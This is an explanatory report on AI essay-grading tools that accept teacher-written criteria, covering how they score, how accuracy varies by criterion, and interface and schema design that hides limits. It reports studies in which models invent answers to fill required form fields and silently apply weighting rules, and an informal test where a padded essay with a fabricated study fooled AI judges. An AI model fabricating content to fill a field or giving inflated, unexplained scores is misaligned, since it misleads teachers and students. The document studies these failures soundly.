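# AI grading tools that accept any criterion: how their design hides limits, and what vendors owe users

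## How AI grading tools turn a criterion into a score

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark open-ended work such as essays, lab reports and written exam answers. An early system, Project Essay Grade, dates from the 1960s. For decades afterwards, mostly testing organisations used such software, because a scoring program had to be trained on hundreds of essays that people had already marked. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made automated scoring practical in ordinary classrooms because they take instructions in plain language. A teacher can now describe a quality in a sentence or two and score a whole class's work on it within minutes.

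Teachers usually mark against a rubric, which lists criteria, such as organisation or use of evidence, and describes work at each score level. Vendors of AI grading tools often build them on another company's language model. Many tools let teachers write their own criteria, which the vendor may never have tested. CoGrader offers, on its product page *AI Marking Tool*, to apply "any custom mark scheme from your school or department". No More Marking's February 2026 teacher guide, *AI-enhanced Custom Tasks*, describes a feature for "any open-ended tasks", such as history essays and science reports. In April 2026 Instructure, which makes the learning platform Canvas, released AI grading against the teacher's own rubric to customers worldwide, though schools have to switch it on.

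### One criterion, step by step

Suppose a history teacher has thirty essays to mark on the causes of the First World War, and one of her criteria is historical accuracy.

A teacher who builds a rubric from scratch in EssayGrader starts with one criterion and one score level. She types a title, adds more levels, and writes a description for each. EssayGrader explains in its help page *Create a rubric (build with AI or from scratch)* that these descriptions "will instruct the AI" about which work belongs at which level. She can instead describe the assignment, "as detailed or as vague" as she likes, and let the AI draft the rubric. But *OASIS* (2026), a paper on another rubric-based grading platform, warns that a vague criterion like "communicates effectively" produces unstable judgments however good the model is. When she clicks the last button, the screen shows falling confetti and the rubric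 is added to her library. EssayGrader suggests that she adjust the wording later if the grades differ from what she expected. None of the steps compares the new criterion with work that a person has already marked.

Next, the tool combines her criterion with a student's essay and sends both to a language model. The vendor FeedbackFruits describes this stage in its *Transparency Note Acai Grading Assistant*. Its software extracts the essay's text and sends it, with the rubric, to an OpenAI model that runs on Microsoft's servers. FeedbackFruits adds its own instructions. It keeps their exact wording private but lists their main elements, which include analysing the work against the rubric and suggesting a rating that fits the scale. The company does not retrain the model for the job. A language model prompted to score or compare work in this way is an AI judge. *I ran over 1,000 API calls*,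 a parent's blog report on testing such models, describes the products more bluntly as "general-purpose chatbots with a rubric pasted into the system prompt".

Researchers' published prompts and code show how little a criterion needs to contain. *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people writing with AI help, uses an adapted prompt to grade essays in the style of a US Advanced Placement English exam. The prompt names the task, leaves a slot for the rubric, and requires the answer as JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The JSON must contain a comment and three whole-number scores, from 0 to 1 for the thesis, 0 to 4 for evidence and commentary, and 0 to 1 for "sophistication". In the code examples of *Autorubric* (2026), a programming framework for rubric scoring, one criterion consists of a numerical weight and a line of free text, "The answer is factually correct",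 which could be replaced with any other sentence.

Some systems use a more elaborate process for this step, though the teacher's criteria are still entered as text. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, graded mathematical proofs by giving the model the problem, the rubric, the instructor's solution and the student's answer. Two copies of the model each chose rubric items and wrote feedback, and a third copy picked the better response. No More Marking uses comparative judgement, in which a judge decides which of two pieces is better and many such decisions are combined into a ranking. Its AI does about 90% of the judging.

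In FeedbackFruits' system, the model then returns a suggested rating, an explanation in three or four bullet points, and a draft review that the teacher can adopt or change. The rating will "always be one of the options present on the rubric". The response also includes technical data, such as why the model stopped writing and whether an error occurred. These data describe the exchange between the two computers, which can succeed even when the model misjudges the essay.

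Finally, the interface shows the teacher the results. EssayGrader's *Review the feedback report* describes a report that pairs a score with a short written comment for each rubric category. The teacher can edit the comments and then click "Mark as reviewed". In Canvas, one click on "Auto-Evaluate" fills in a rating and a comment for every criterion, and the teacher must review and approve them before submitting the assessment. So the history teacher might see a 3 for organisation, a 4 for use of evidence and a 3 for historical accuracy, each with a fluent sentence or two beside it. The rows look alike even though some criteria can be judged much more accurately than others.

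A teacher may well catch some of an AI grading tool's mistakes. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading platform with their classes. Students submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI graded a median of 92% of submissions. One marine biology teacher noticed that the tool had scored some students out of 20 when the assessment was worth 10. That error was visible in the score itself, but a teacher would have to check an essay's claims to find out that a 3 for historical accuracy should have been a 1.

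### What the older systems needed first

Before language models, nobody could add a criterion this easily. The best-documented older system is e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, has used since 1999. According to Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, developers of systems of that generation collected a few hundred essays on one question and had as many people as possible score them. They then used software to measure countable features of each essay, and a statistical procedure to find the combination of features that best predicted the human scores. The resulting formula was used to score new essays on the same question.

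A college that wanted e-rater to score its own question had to supply the raw material. The conditions in ETS's *Custom Applications for the e-rater Scoring Engine* include:

- at least 350 student responses to the question
- two independent scores for each response, from readers trained to use the scoring guide
- examples across the whole score range
- students identical or similar to those who would later use the question

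Only after that does ETS build and certify a model.

The qualities on offer were also fixed. ETS sold e-rater to schools as part of a writing service called Criterion. According to ETS's *How the Criterion Service Works*, teachers could write their own essay topics, but the feedback came in five set categories: grammar, usage, mechanics, style, and organisation and development. Each had a definite meaning that a teacher could look up. Organisation, in the version Attali and Burstein describe, measured how far an essay fell short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. This definition is crude, but a teacher could read it and decide whether she agreed with it.

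ETS's Criterion had no box where the history teacher could have typed "historical accuracy". *A Student Guide to Using Criterion*, published by ETS, told students that the service "doesn't score your content". Richard Swartz, an ETS director, told the reporter Kathleen Kennedy Manzo that the computer "can't evaluate the quality of ideas like a teacher can" (*Essay Grading Goes Digital*, Manzo, 2017; first published in 2003). According to ETS's *Criterion FAQ*, if an essay differed too much from those in its database, the service also posted a warning, called an Advisory, that it could not give an accurate score.

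Even so, the older systems did not assess writing well. Manzo met seventh-graders in California who had learned to write "schmoozy" essays, full of the words and phrases that the program scored highly, and ETS conceded that e-rater could overrate an illogical but well-written argument. The older systems also did not always need data for each new question. Version 2 of e-rater could use a single scoring model across many questions, and ETS explained that new questions needed no change to the engine because it "emphasizes form over content". The limit on topics had therefore loosened well before language models arrived, though in a way that largely ignored what the essays were about, and the limit on criteria remained. Some current products still use a separate model for each question, including a marking tool from Inspera whose models improve as teachers mark more answers.

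Language models removed both limits. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, write that AI judges are supposed to eliminate the work of gathering data and engineering a system for each task. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, similarly write that development can shift to writing prompts, which non-experts find easier.

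Developers trained older grading programs on essays marked by people, and they could compare the programs' scores with those marks. Because the programs could not run without marked essays, somebody always had the means to check the scores. An AI judge needs no marked essays, so it can score historical accuracy on the day a teacher invents the criterion, before anyone has marked an essay against her wording. This helps a busy teacher a lot, but it leaves no human marks to check the scores against.

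The evidence can still be collected, but only if someone sets out to do it. Baumartz and colleagues did so for 103 criteria in economics and medical education, using 631 student responses, each rated by two to five people. The results were encouraging for most criteria, but the researchers still concluded that validation against human ratings "remains necessary". *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) raises particular doubts about using AI judges to measure separate qualities whose boundaries are poorly defined. Custom criteria will often describe qualities like these.

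### How to measure whether a score is right

Consistency and validity need separate checks. Consistency is how closely the scores agree when the same work is scored repeatedly. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is consistent but always wrong.

The blog experiment shows the same split in grading. Four OpenAI models scored each essay twenty times under each rubric. One essay was a mediocre piece dressed up with fancy vocabulary, phrases from the rubric and an invented Stanford study. Under a lenient rubric, three of the four models gave it 10 out of 10. A teacher who reran the tool to check that the score was stable would have been reassured. This was one essay in an informal test, so it is little evidence of how often such failures happen, but it does show that rerunning the tool cannot detect them.

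To test validity, researchers usually compare the tool's marks with marks from people they trust. They do this with several measures, which can disagree.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the tool's mark and the human's, ignoring whether the tool was too high or too low. If the tool is 2 marks out on one essay and 4 on another, the mean absolute error is 3.

Rank-order agreement is how closely the tool's ranking of a set of essays by quality matches the human's. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 (identical order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). If there are no ties, the formula for n essays is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the ranks the tool and the human give an essay.

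Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) measures agreement on the marks themselves, with a correction for chance. It divides the average squared gap between the two markers' marks by the average squared gap expected if those marks were paired at random, then subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, a four-mark gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-mark gap.

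Yeadon and colleagues give an example of why one summary figure is not enough. Five essays have trusted marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A tool returns the same marks in reverse order, so the best essay gets 12 and the worst gets 20. The average is still 16 and the spread is identical, so a department that looked only at the distribution of grades would see nothing wrong. The rank correlation, however, is −1, which means the order is completely reversed.

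Two more imaginary tools are useful for comparison with that one. One takes 3 marks off every essay, and the other gives every essay 16.

| Tool | Marks for the five essays | Average | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 13 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Lazy | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 2.4 | undefined | 0 |
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 16 | 4.8 | −1 | −1 |

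The lazy tool has the lowest mean absolute error of the three, but its scores don't distinguish between the essays at all. The harsh tool has a larger error but ranks the essays in exactly the right order, and a teacher could correct its scores by adding 3 marks to each. The order is crucial when marks decide who passes or who moves up a set, but the size of the error also matters when a student wants to know whether an essay has reached a fixed standard.

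Even good agreement with human markers is incomplete evidence of validity. Attali and Burstein point out that a program that measures only essay length can agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with each other, yet nobody would call length a valid measure of writing. Human marks are also noisy, and Yeadon and colleagues note that disagreement among markers limits how much anyone can claim from a comparison with them.

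Every one of these measures requires trusted marks for the same work on the same criterion, but the history teacher's screen shows only the tool's marks. In Canvas, an error message appears if a criterion or a rating lacks a title or description, according to Instructure's *How do I use the IgniteAI Grading Assistance for SpeedGrader*. The same help page lists the feature's limitations, including that it does not verify factual claims. A teacher who fills in every box for "historical accuracy" still gets a rating and a comment. To see more details about the feature, she has to click an information icon beside the button.

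The central question, then, is what a user can learn from the interface alone about which criteria the tool is able to judge.

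## How much accuracy varies from one criterion to the next

Comparisons with human markers suggest that the history teacher can't trust every row on her screen equally, because an AI judge assesses some criteria better than others. A single accuracy figure for the whole tool wouldn't show her these differences. A model's rankings may closely match a person's for one kind of work and barely match them for another. Within a single essay, it may score one quality about right and another a full point too low on a five-point scale.

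### Exam answers, plots and essays

Yeadon and colleagues, physicists at Durham University, tested how much the type of work matters. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark physics work that people had already marked. The work included answers to university exam questions, answers to shorter questions from school exams and textbooks, and essays of about 300 words on topics such as the history of electricity. It also included plots, which are graphs drawn with computer code, from a laboratory course. DeepSeek and Grok could not read images, so only the other three models marked the plots.

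The table gives the range across models when they had no model answers or marked examples to work from.

| Type of work | Amount | Rank correlation between AI and human marks | Agreement among the human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 | 0.61 to 0.69 | one marker per question |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 | 0.72 to 0.85 | all three gave the same mark on 77% |
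| Plots | 1,400 | 0.84 to 0.91 | rank correlation of about 0.8 |
| Essays | 55 scripts of five essays each | −0.01 to 0.15 | rank correlation of 0.05 |

The models ranked the plots very similarly to people, but their ranking of the essays was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

The researchers then gave the models the guidance that the human markers had used for the essays, and later added five example scripts with their marks, ranging from weak to strong. Neither step improved the ranking. With the examples, the correlations ran from −0.02 to 0.11, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. But the average error of the five models combined fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, less than half the 6.8 marks that typically separated two human markers. The examples had mostly shown the models where marks usually fall, so their marks were much like those of the tool that gives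 every essay 16.

There are reasons to be cautious about the good results too. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the exam, school and textbook questions, because the researchers had no usable student answers. The researchers treat those correlations as an upper limit for a real class. For the plots, the models also saw the student's preceding work in the same file, while the human markers judged the finished document.

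Yeadon and colleagues attribute the pattern to how clearly each task defines a correct response. A marker can check a plot for labelled axes, sensible units and a suitable scale, but has to balance content, argument, structure and style when grading an essay. If they are right, a criterion like "labels both axes" should be much safer to hand to an AI judge than one like "argues persuasively", although the study compared whole tasks, not single criteria.

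The models sometimes made mistakes even when the target was clear. On 13 of the school and textbook questions, all five models gave full marks to an answer that the human markers scored at zero. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer was well laid out and had the right units, but it gave about 4 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The correct figure was about 28 million because the air above also presses down. Once the researchers supplied the official solutions, only 2 such cases remained.

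If the history teacher gives the tool no reference facts for her historical accuracy criterion, it may well credit a plausible error. But when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong reference solutions, the average error rose from 9–19% of the available marks, depending on the model, to 22–38%. In some cases, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it did not match the false one. A mistake in a teacher's answer key could therefore affect the whole class's marks.

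### Different criteria on the same essay

A rubric usually applies several criteria to one piece of work, and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* comes closer to that situation. The researchers used 6,482 essays by English learners, each with human scores on six criteria, from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They tested older models that anyone can download and run, and left out commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude. These are the results for the strongest model, Llama 3.1 70B. One version of the prompt gave it only the names of the criteria and the scale, and the other gave it the full rubric, with a description of each score level.

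| Criterion | QWK, names only | QWK, full rubric | Average difference from the human score, names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.12 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.74 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | 0.20 | −1.05 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | 0.16 | −1.04 |

The average over the six criteria, with names only, is 0.32. A vendor could truthfully publish that number, but it would make the tool look much worse on cohesion than it is and much better on grammar.

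The last column helps to explain the gap. On grammar, the model's scores were about a full point below the human ones on average. QWK penalises that sort of severity, as it did with the harsh tool. The effect is visible when QWK is written as

QWK = 2rs₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of marks (how spread out they are), r is the correlation between them, and d is the gap between their averages. The paper reports the spreads as well as the gaps, so it is possible to estimate what would happen if someone removed the gap by adding a constant to every score. Grammar would rise from 0.20 to about 0.49, and cohesion would barely move, from 0.57 to about 0.58. The estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over two batches of essays. Still, most of the difference between these two criteria seems to come from severity, and the model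 can tell better grammar from worse to a moderate degree.

A student who gets a 2 for grammar from the tool might have got a 3 from a person. A teacher could correct for this severity using a small set of essays she had marked herself, but she would first have to know that the tool was severe.

The researchers suggest that human markers forgive errors when the message is clear. They add that their prompt did not say the writers were learners, so the model may have graded them by a native speaker's standard. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) saw similar behaviour with school essays in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Essays that human raters gave top marks often contained small spelling or punctuation errors, and the models tended to mark them down for these.

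The criteria an AI judge scores most accurately can change from one collection of essays to another, so these results don't support a general rule such as that AI judges handle structure better than language. The same Llama model also scored 8,487 essays from a second collection of learners' writing, which has three criteria. Given only the criteria's names, it did best on language, with a QWK of 0.46, compared with 0.39 for both organisation and content. The errors were also of a different kind. On content, the model scored some essays too high and others too low, and its scores were only 0.18 points too high on average, so subtracting a constant would hardly help.

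*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports large differences in commercial models' accuracy between criteria. The researchers selected 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words from a UK university, each already marked by one academic on seven criteria. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked the essays on the same criteria under four arrangements. In the simplest, the model had only the essay and the rubric. In the other three, it marked the essays one after another in a single chat. One of these three also gave the model human marks to learn from, and another gave it both human marks and feedback.

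The largest average gap was on content, where ChatGPT-4o gave 16.1 more marks out of 100 than the human markers when it worked through the essays in one chat. The largest gap in the other direction was on presentation, where the same model gave 8 fewer marks when it had only the essay and the rubric. On "justification", the averages ranged from 7.4 marks below the human figure to 3.6 above it.

The models came closer to the human marks on the more reflective parts of the assignment than on content, structure and the use of citations, where Kay and colleagues had expected them to do well. The researchers found no common feature that explained which criteria the models marked well. If specialists with all the marks couldn't explain the pattern, a teacher is unlikely to guess it from the name of a criterion.

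### How an overall mark hides the differences

Errors on separate criteria can cancel out. If a tool is 10 marks too generous on content and 10 too harsh on presentation, and the two criteria count equally, the overall mark is correct, but the student still gets misleading advice about what to work on.

Kay and colleagues found something similar. The models' average overall mark was between 3.6 marks below and 7.3 marks above the human average, depending on the model and the arrangement, and a university might accept that difference. For single essays, however, the overall mark could be 24 marks too low or 21 too high, and the mark for organisation could be 37 too low or 40 too high.

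The average level of the models' marks depended heavily on the criterion, but the models bunched their marks towards the middle in much the same way on all the criteria. Their marks had only 28% to 76% of the spread of the human marks, so weak essays tended to get marks that were too high and strong essays marks that were too low.

Even for a single overall mark, accuracy at one university is a poor guide to accuracy at another. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the correct degree class for 63% of assignments at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan University. The University of Cambridge announced the results in May 2026 in *AI not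 yet good enough to mark university essays*.

The Cambridge announcement attributed these differences to the range of grades at each university. Models that bunch their marks in the middle will do better where most of the human marks are also in the middle. But in the fuller analysis, Corsi and colleagues calculated that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. The rest came from less accurate marking at Manchester Metropolitan of work in the same grade band. For assignments that human markers had put in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The cause could lie in the assignments, the students' writing or the local marking habits, and the study could not separate these.

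So a vendor can't measure accuracy on "critical analysis" at one university and report it as a property of the tool, because accuracy depends on the model, the prompt and the students' work.

### Why reruns and second opinions are poor warnings

A stable score can still be wrong, as in the blog experiment, and rerunning the tool won't reliably show a teacher which criteria it marks badly. Kay and colleagues had two models each mark 15 essays five times, with only the essay and the rubric. Content was the most stable of the seven criteria for both models, with a typical spread of 1.6 marks between runs. But the models' later marks also differed most from the human average on content, although the largest gap arose when the model marked the essays in a single chat.

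Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied stability more closely. Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing. It uses the pattern of answers in an exam to estimate how able each student is and how each question behaves. Choi and colleagues put the piece of work in the place of the student and the wording of the prompt in the place of the question. They gave seven AI judges an original prompt and three trivially altered versions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Their model of the scores is

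P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the underlying quality of the piece. β is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and each score level has its own β. α describes how sharply the judge separates better pieces from worse ones. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β values, but θ stays the same, because changing a comma in the prompt does not change the quality of the piece.

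A judge had to pass two tests on each criterion. First, the similarity in quality among pieces with the same score could vary by no more than 10% between versions of the prompt. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between pieces rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

No judge passed both tests on every criterion, and closely related models failed on different criteria. On a set of article summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, fluency and faithfulness to the source but failed on coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini passed on relevance and coherence but failed on fluency and faithfulness. A warning that coherence scores are unreliable would therefore apply to GPT-4o but not to GPT-4o-mini.

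Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings. When Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated chatbot answers, its helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the human ones. For verbosity the correlation was −0.03, which means essentially no relation. Both criteria scored very high on a conventional measure of consistency across the four prompts, at 0.98 and 0.93 out of 1, although neither passed the stricter test. The prompt's wording may partly explain the verbosity result, because it described verbosity as whether the response was "appropriately detailed", which is not what most people mean by the word. But two other judges reached 0.40 with the same prompt. These experiments used older models and texts that were not student work, so the exact numbers don't carry over to essays. They show, however, that a judge can be very consistent on two criteria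 but valid, to some extent, on only one.

Asking a second model to grade the same work is not much safer than relying on one. In the three-university study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about 19%. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

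At Durham, disagreement between models was a very good warning sign for the school and textbook questions, where the size of the disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the models' combined error. When a question has one right answer and two models give different marks, at least one of them must be wrong. The correlation was 0.40 for university exam questions, 0.13 for plots, and −0.28 for essays. Disagreement is therefore most useful as a warning on tasks with a single right answer, where a teacher could most easily check the marks herself.

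### Human markers disagree too

Human graders also disagree with each other, probably more on some criteria than on others. A low correlation between a tool's marks and human marks may therefore reflect a vague criterion or unreliable human marks rather than a fault in the tool.

The Durham essays support this objection. The five human markers had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with each other, so the models had almost nothing stable to match. It is possible to estimate how much this limits the test. If the reliability of one marker is r, the reliability of an average over k markers is

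kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and the highest correlation that even a perfect judge could expect with that average is the square root of the result. At Durham r was 0.035 and there were five markers. That gives a reliability of about 0.15 and a ceiling of about 0.39. The best model scored 0.15. The models did fall short, then, but against a ceiling far below 1, and the estimate of r is itself uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues warn against reading their result as proof that language models are inherently poor at judging essays. They advise departments to check whether human markers can rank the work reliably before asking whether an AI can.

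The objection is weaker where people do agree. Mathew and colleagues tested six GPT and Llama models on American school essays that two human raters had scored. The raters agreed with each other at a QWK of 0.72, while no model exceeded 0.30 with either rater. Some of that shortfall is again due to severity. On one of the two essay tasks, the best model's scores had an ordinary correlation of 0.57 with a human rater's, compared with 0.72 between the two raters, so the models ranked essays better than the QWK figures suggest.

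Corsi and colleagues compare their results with older research on university marking, in which correlations between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. The strongest single model at Cambridge had a correlation of 0.67, within that range. The strongest at the other two universities had correlations of 0.46 and 0.43, just below it.

There is much less evidence on single criteria. Kay and colleagues had one human marker per essay, and the study of learners' essays used one reference score for each criterion, so neither study can show whether two teachers would also have agreed more about cohesion than about grammar. Some of the differences between criteria in those studies could therefore come from the human marking. An average gap of 16 marks, or of a full point on a five-point scale, is harder to explain this way, because random disagreement between markers would tend to cancel out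 over many essays, though a shared difference in standards would not.

The two explanations also call for different action. If trained teachers can't agree on what counts as "sophistication", a better model won't help, and the teacher should rewrite the criterion or drop it. If the teachers agree but the tool's scores differ from theirs, she should mark that criterion herself or correct the scores. She can't tell which situation she is in from a score of 3 out of 5 alone.

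### More detailed wording and newer models

EssayGrader advises users to adjust the wording when grades look wrong, but a fuller description only sometimes improves the scores. When the Llama model gave the school essays one overall score, the full rubric raised its QWK from 0.53 to 0.60. But when the model had to score six criteria on the learners' essays, the full rubric lowered agreement on all six. The researchers suspect that long descriptions of many criteria interfere with each other. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 versions of their prompt and found that the full rubric helped none of the three models. It made Gemini's marks worse by about 1.3 marks on average and had almost no effect on the other two.

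Choi and colleagues found that detailed definitions generally made judges less sensitive to small changes in the prompt but did little to improve how well the judges separated good work from bad. A teacher who expands a vague criterion may see steadier scores and mistake them for more accurate ones.

Mathew and colleagues compared successive generations of models and found no consistent gain. Llama 4 Scout agreed with the human raters less than Llama 3 did on the American school essays, but more on a set of learners' essays. In Kay and colleagues' study, the newer GPT-5.1 Instant was less consistent than ChatGPT-4o on all seven criteria. These comparisons are not entirely fair to the newer generation, since some of the newer models were small or fast versions.

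The most recent models in any of these studies are the three that Corsi and colleagues ran in March 2026, and those models gave only overall marks. The figures for separate criteria come from older models, so they don't show whether models released later in 2026 have narrowed the gaps. A newer model could be much better at grammar or content, or better at one and worse at the other. Corsi and colleagues add that a vendor can update a model without notice, in which case its accuracy on every criterion may change with no visible change on the teacher's screen.

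## Why the tool gives a score whatever the criterion

A rubric row that a grading tool judges badly looks just like one it judges well, partly because of the format the language model has to answer in. The model may also fill gaps in the rubric without mentioning it, write a fluent comment for any score, and let one overall impression of the essay affect several rows.

### A required number in every row

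Software that displays a rubric needs a value for each row, so developers often make the model's answer follow a schema, a template that lists the fields an answer must contain and the values each field may take. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs*, the model's output will then always follow the schema, so developers "don't need to worry about the model omitting a required key". This prevents software errors. But if the field for historical accuracy accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5, the model can't use it to indicate that it has too little information to give a score.

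*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what models do when they have no evidence for a required field. Thirteen models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post. They could see that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, but in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a form with required fields. Nine smaller models also made up a reaction every time on the form, though most of them usually did so in prose too.

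Another of Usman's tests used a form more like a rubric row, which combines a score from a fixed list with a free-text comment. The models received records of customer-support calls that nobody had transcribed. One field was for the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 picked a mood in all 20 trials. In a free-text field for a typical quote, it wrote that no quote was available. In a grading tool, a warning about missing evidence could therefore appear in the comment while the score beside it looks normal, and a teacher who only skims the scores would miss it.

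A vendor can't assume that an instruction such as "do not guess" will solve this. When models answered in prose, a similar instruction cut invented answers from 39% to 4%, but on the form with required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models Usman tested, including GPT-5.5.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the social media form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose, although grading software that expects a number would probably treat this as an error. Some models did better when given an explicit "insufficient evidence" option. When the call transcripts were available, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly. An essay contains at least some evidence about most criteria, so Usman's results apply most directly to criteria for which the text contains no evidence.

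The numbering of the scale can also affect the score. In an experiment reported in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, so that the best work might get a 1 instead of a 5. They then converted the scores back. If the AI judges had followed only the descriptions, the two sets of scores would have agreed about as closely as two ordinary runs. In 25 cases, agreement clearly fell by more than the 0.02 that the researchers allowed for chance variation. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity. They consider AI judges broadly trustworthy on average, but changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points.

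### How models fill gaps in a rubric

Suppose the history teacher adds a criterion called "quality of argument", which covers both a clear thesis and fair treatment of opposing views. One essay has a clear thesis but ignores opposing views, while another treats them fairly but never reaches a conclusion. Her rubric doesn't determine which essay should score higher because she hasn't said how much each quality counts, so anyone who ranks them has to add their own rule.

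In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) use the term "silent value completion" for cases where the rubric doesn't determine a winner and an AI judge picks one without stating the rule it needed. In their example, two answers explain how to get to campus. Answer A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends one way and is only 12 words long. If each of A's two strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's two has a weight of 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

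In general, let x be the difference between two answers on a criterion (positive if A is better) and w the weight of that criterion. The rubric supports A only if

Σwx > 0

for every set of weights that the rubric allows. In the campus example, the sum ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on pairs of short answers for which they knew the correct result on each of five criteria. They showed it 200 pairs with conflicting strengths, each in both orders. When the instructions didn't say how to weigh the criteria against each other, the model picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the rule it had used. It had assessed all five criteria correctly in 153 of the 176, so misreading was rarely the cause. When the instructions allowed a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion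 and worse on none, the model never picked a winner for these pairs. The researchers also changed the output format between the two tests, so the instruction may not explain the whole improvement.

Six smaller models did worse. Even when given the strict rule and the correct results for each criterion, they picked winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts. Whenever one of these models made the same choice after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it had chosen the answer that was better on more criteria, although the instructions explicitly banned that rule.

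These comparisons of short artificial answers resemble No More Marking's comparative judgement more than rubric scoring. But a single score for "quality of argument" also depends on how the model weighs the qualities that make up a good argument. The teacher could state the weights herself, but only if she noticed they were missing.

The same problem can affect an overall grade. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge's own criterion scores explained from 10% (DeepSeek-R1-32B) to 74% (GPT-4o-mini) of the variation in its overall verdict. A tool that calculates the total from the criterion scores avoids this problem, but one that asks the model for a separate overall grade may show a total that doesn't follow from those scores.

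### How much the rubric's wording matters

Teachers may spend a long time describing each score level, but the descriptions sometimes have little effect. Lin (2026) tested this in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, using questions from Taiwanese national exams. Six versions of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, set to different levels of reasoning effort, each wrote a set of answers and then graded all six sets. For twelve of the questions, Lin repeated the grading with parts of the rubric removed.

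The measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

| What the judges had besides the question and the student's answer | Agreement between the AI judges |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and score levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
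| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference as long as the judges still had the official answer. Without that answer, they agreed much less and gave higher marks. They could still separate good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could work out for themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between the writers' scores shrank to about a third.

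For historical accuracy, then, a list of correct dates and events may help the tool more than a longer description of what a 4 looks like. The experiment can't settle whether this holds for essays. Exam boards often publish no official answer to essay questions, and three of the twelve questions were of this kind. On these, the six writers' average scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, whether the judges had a detailed rubric or nothing at all. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human marked them, so Lin could not determine which, and the agreement figures don't show whether any of the scores were valid.

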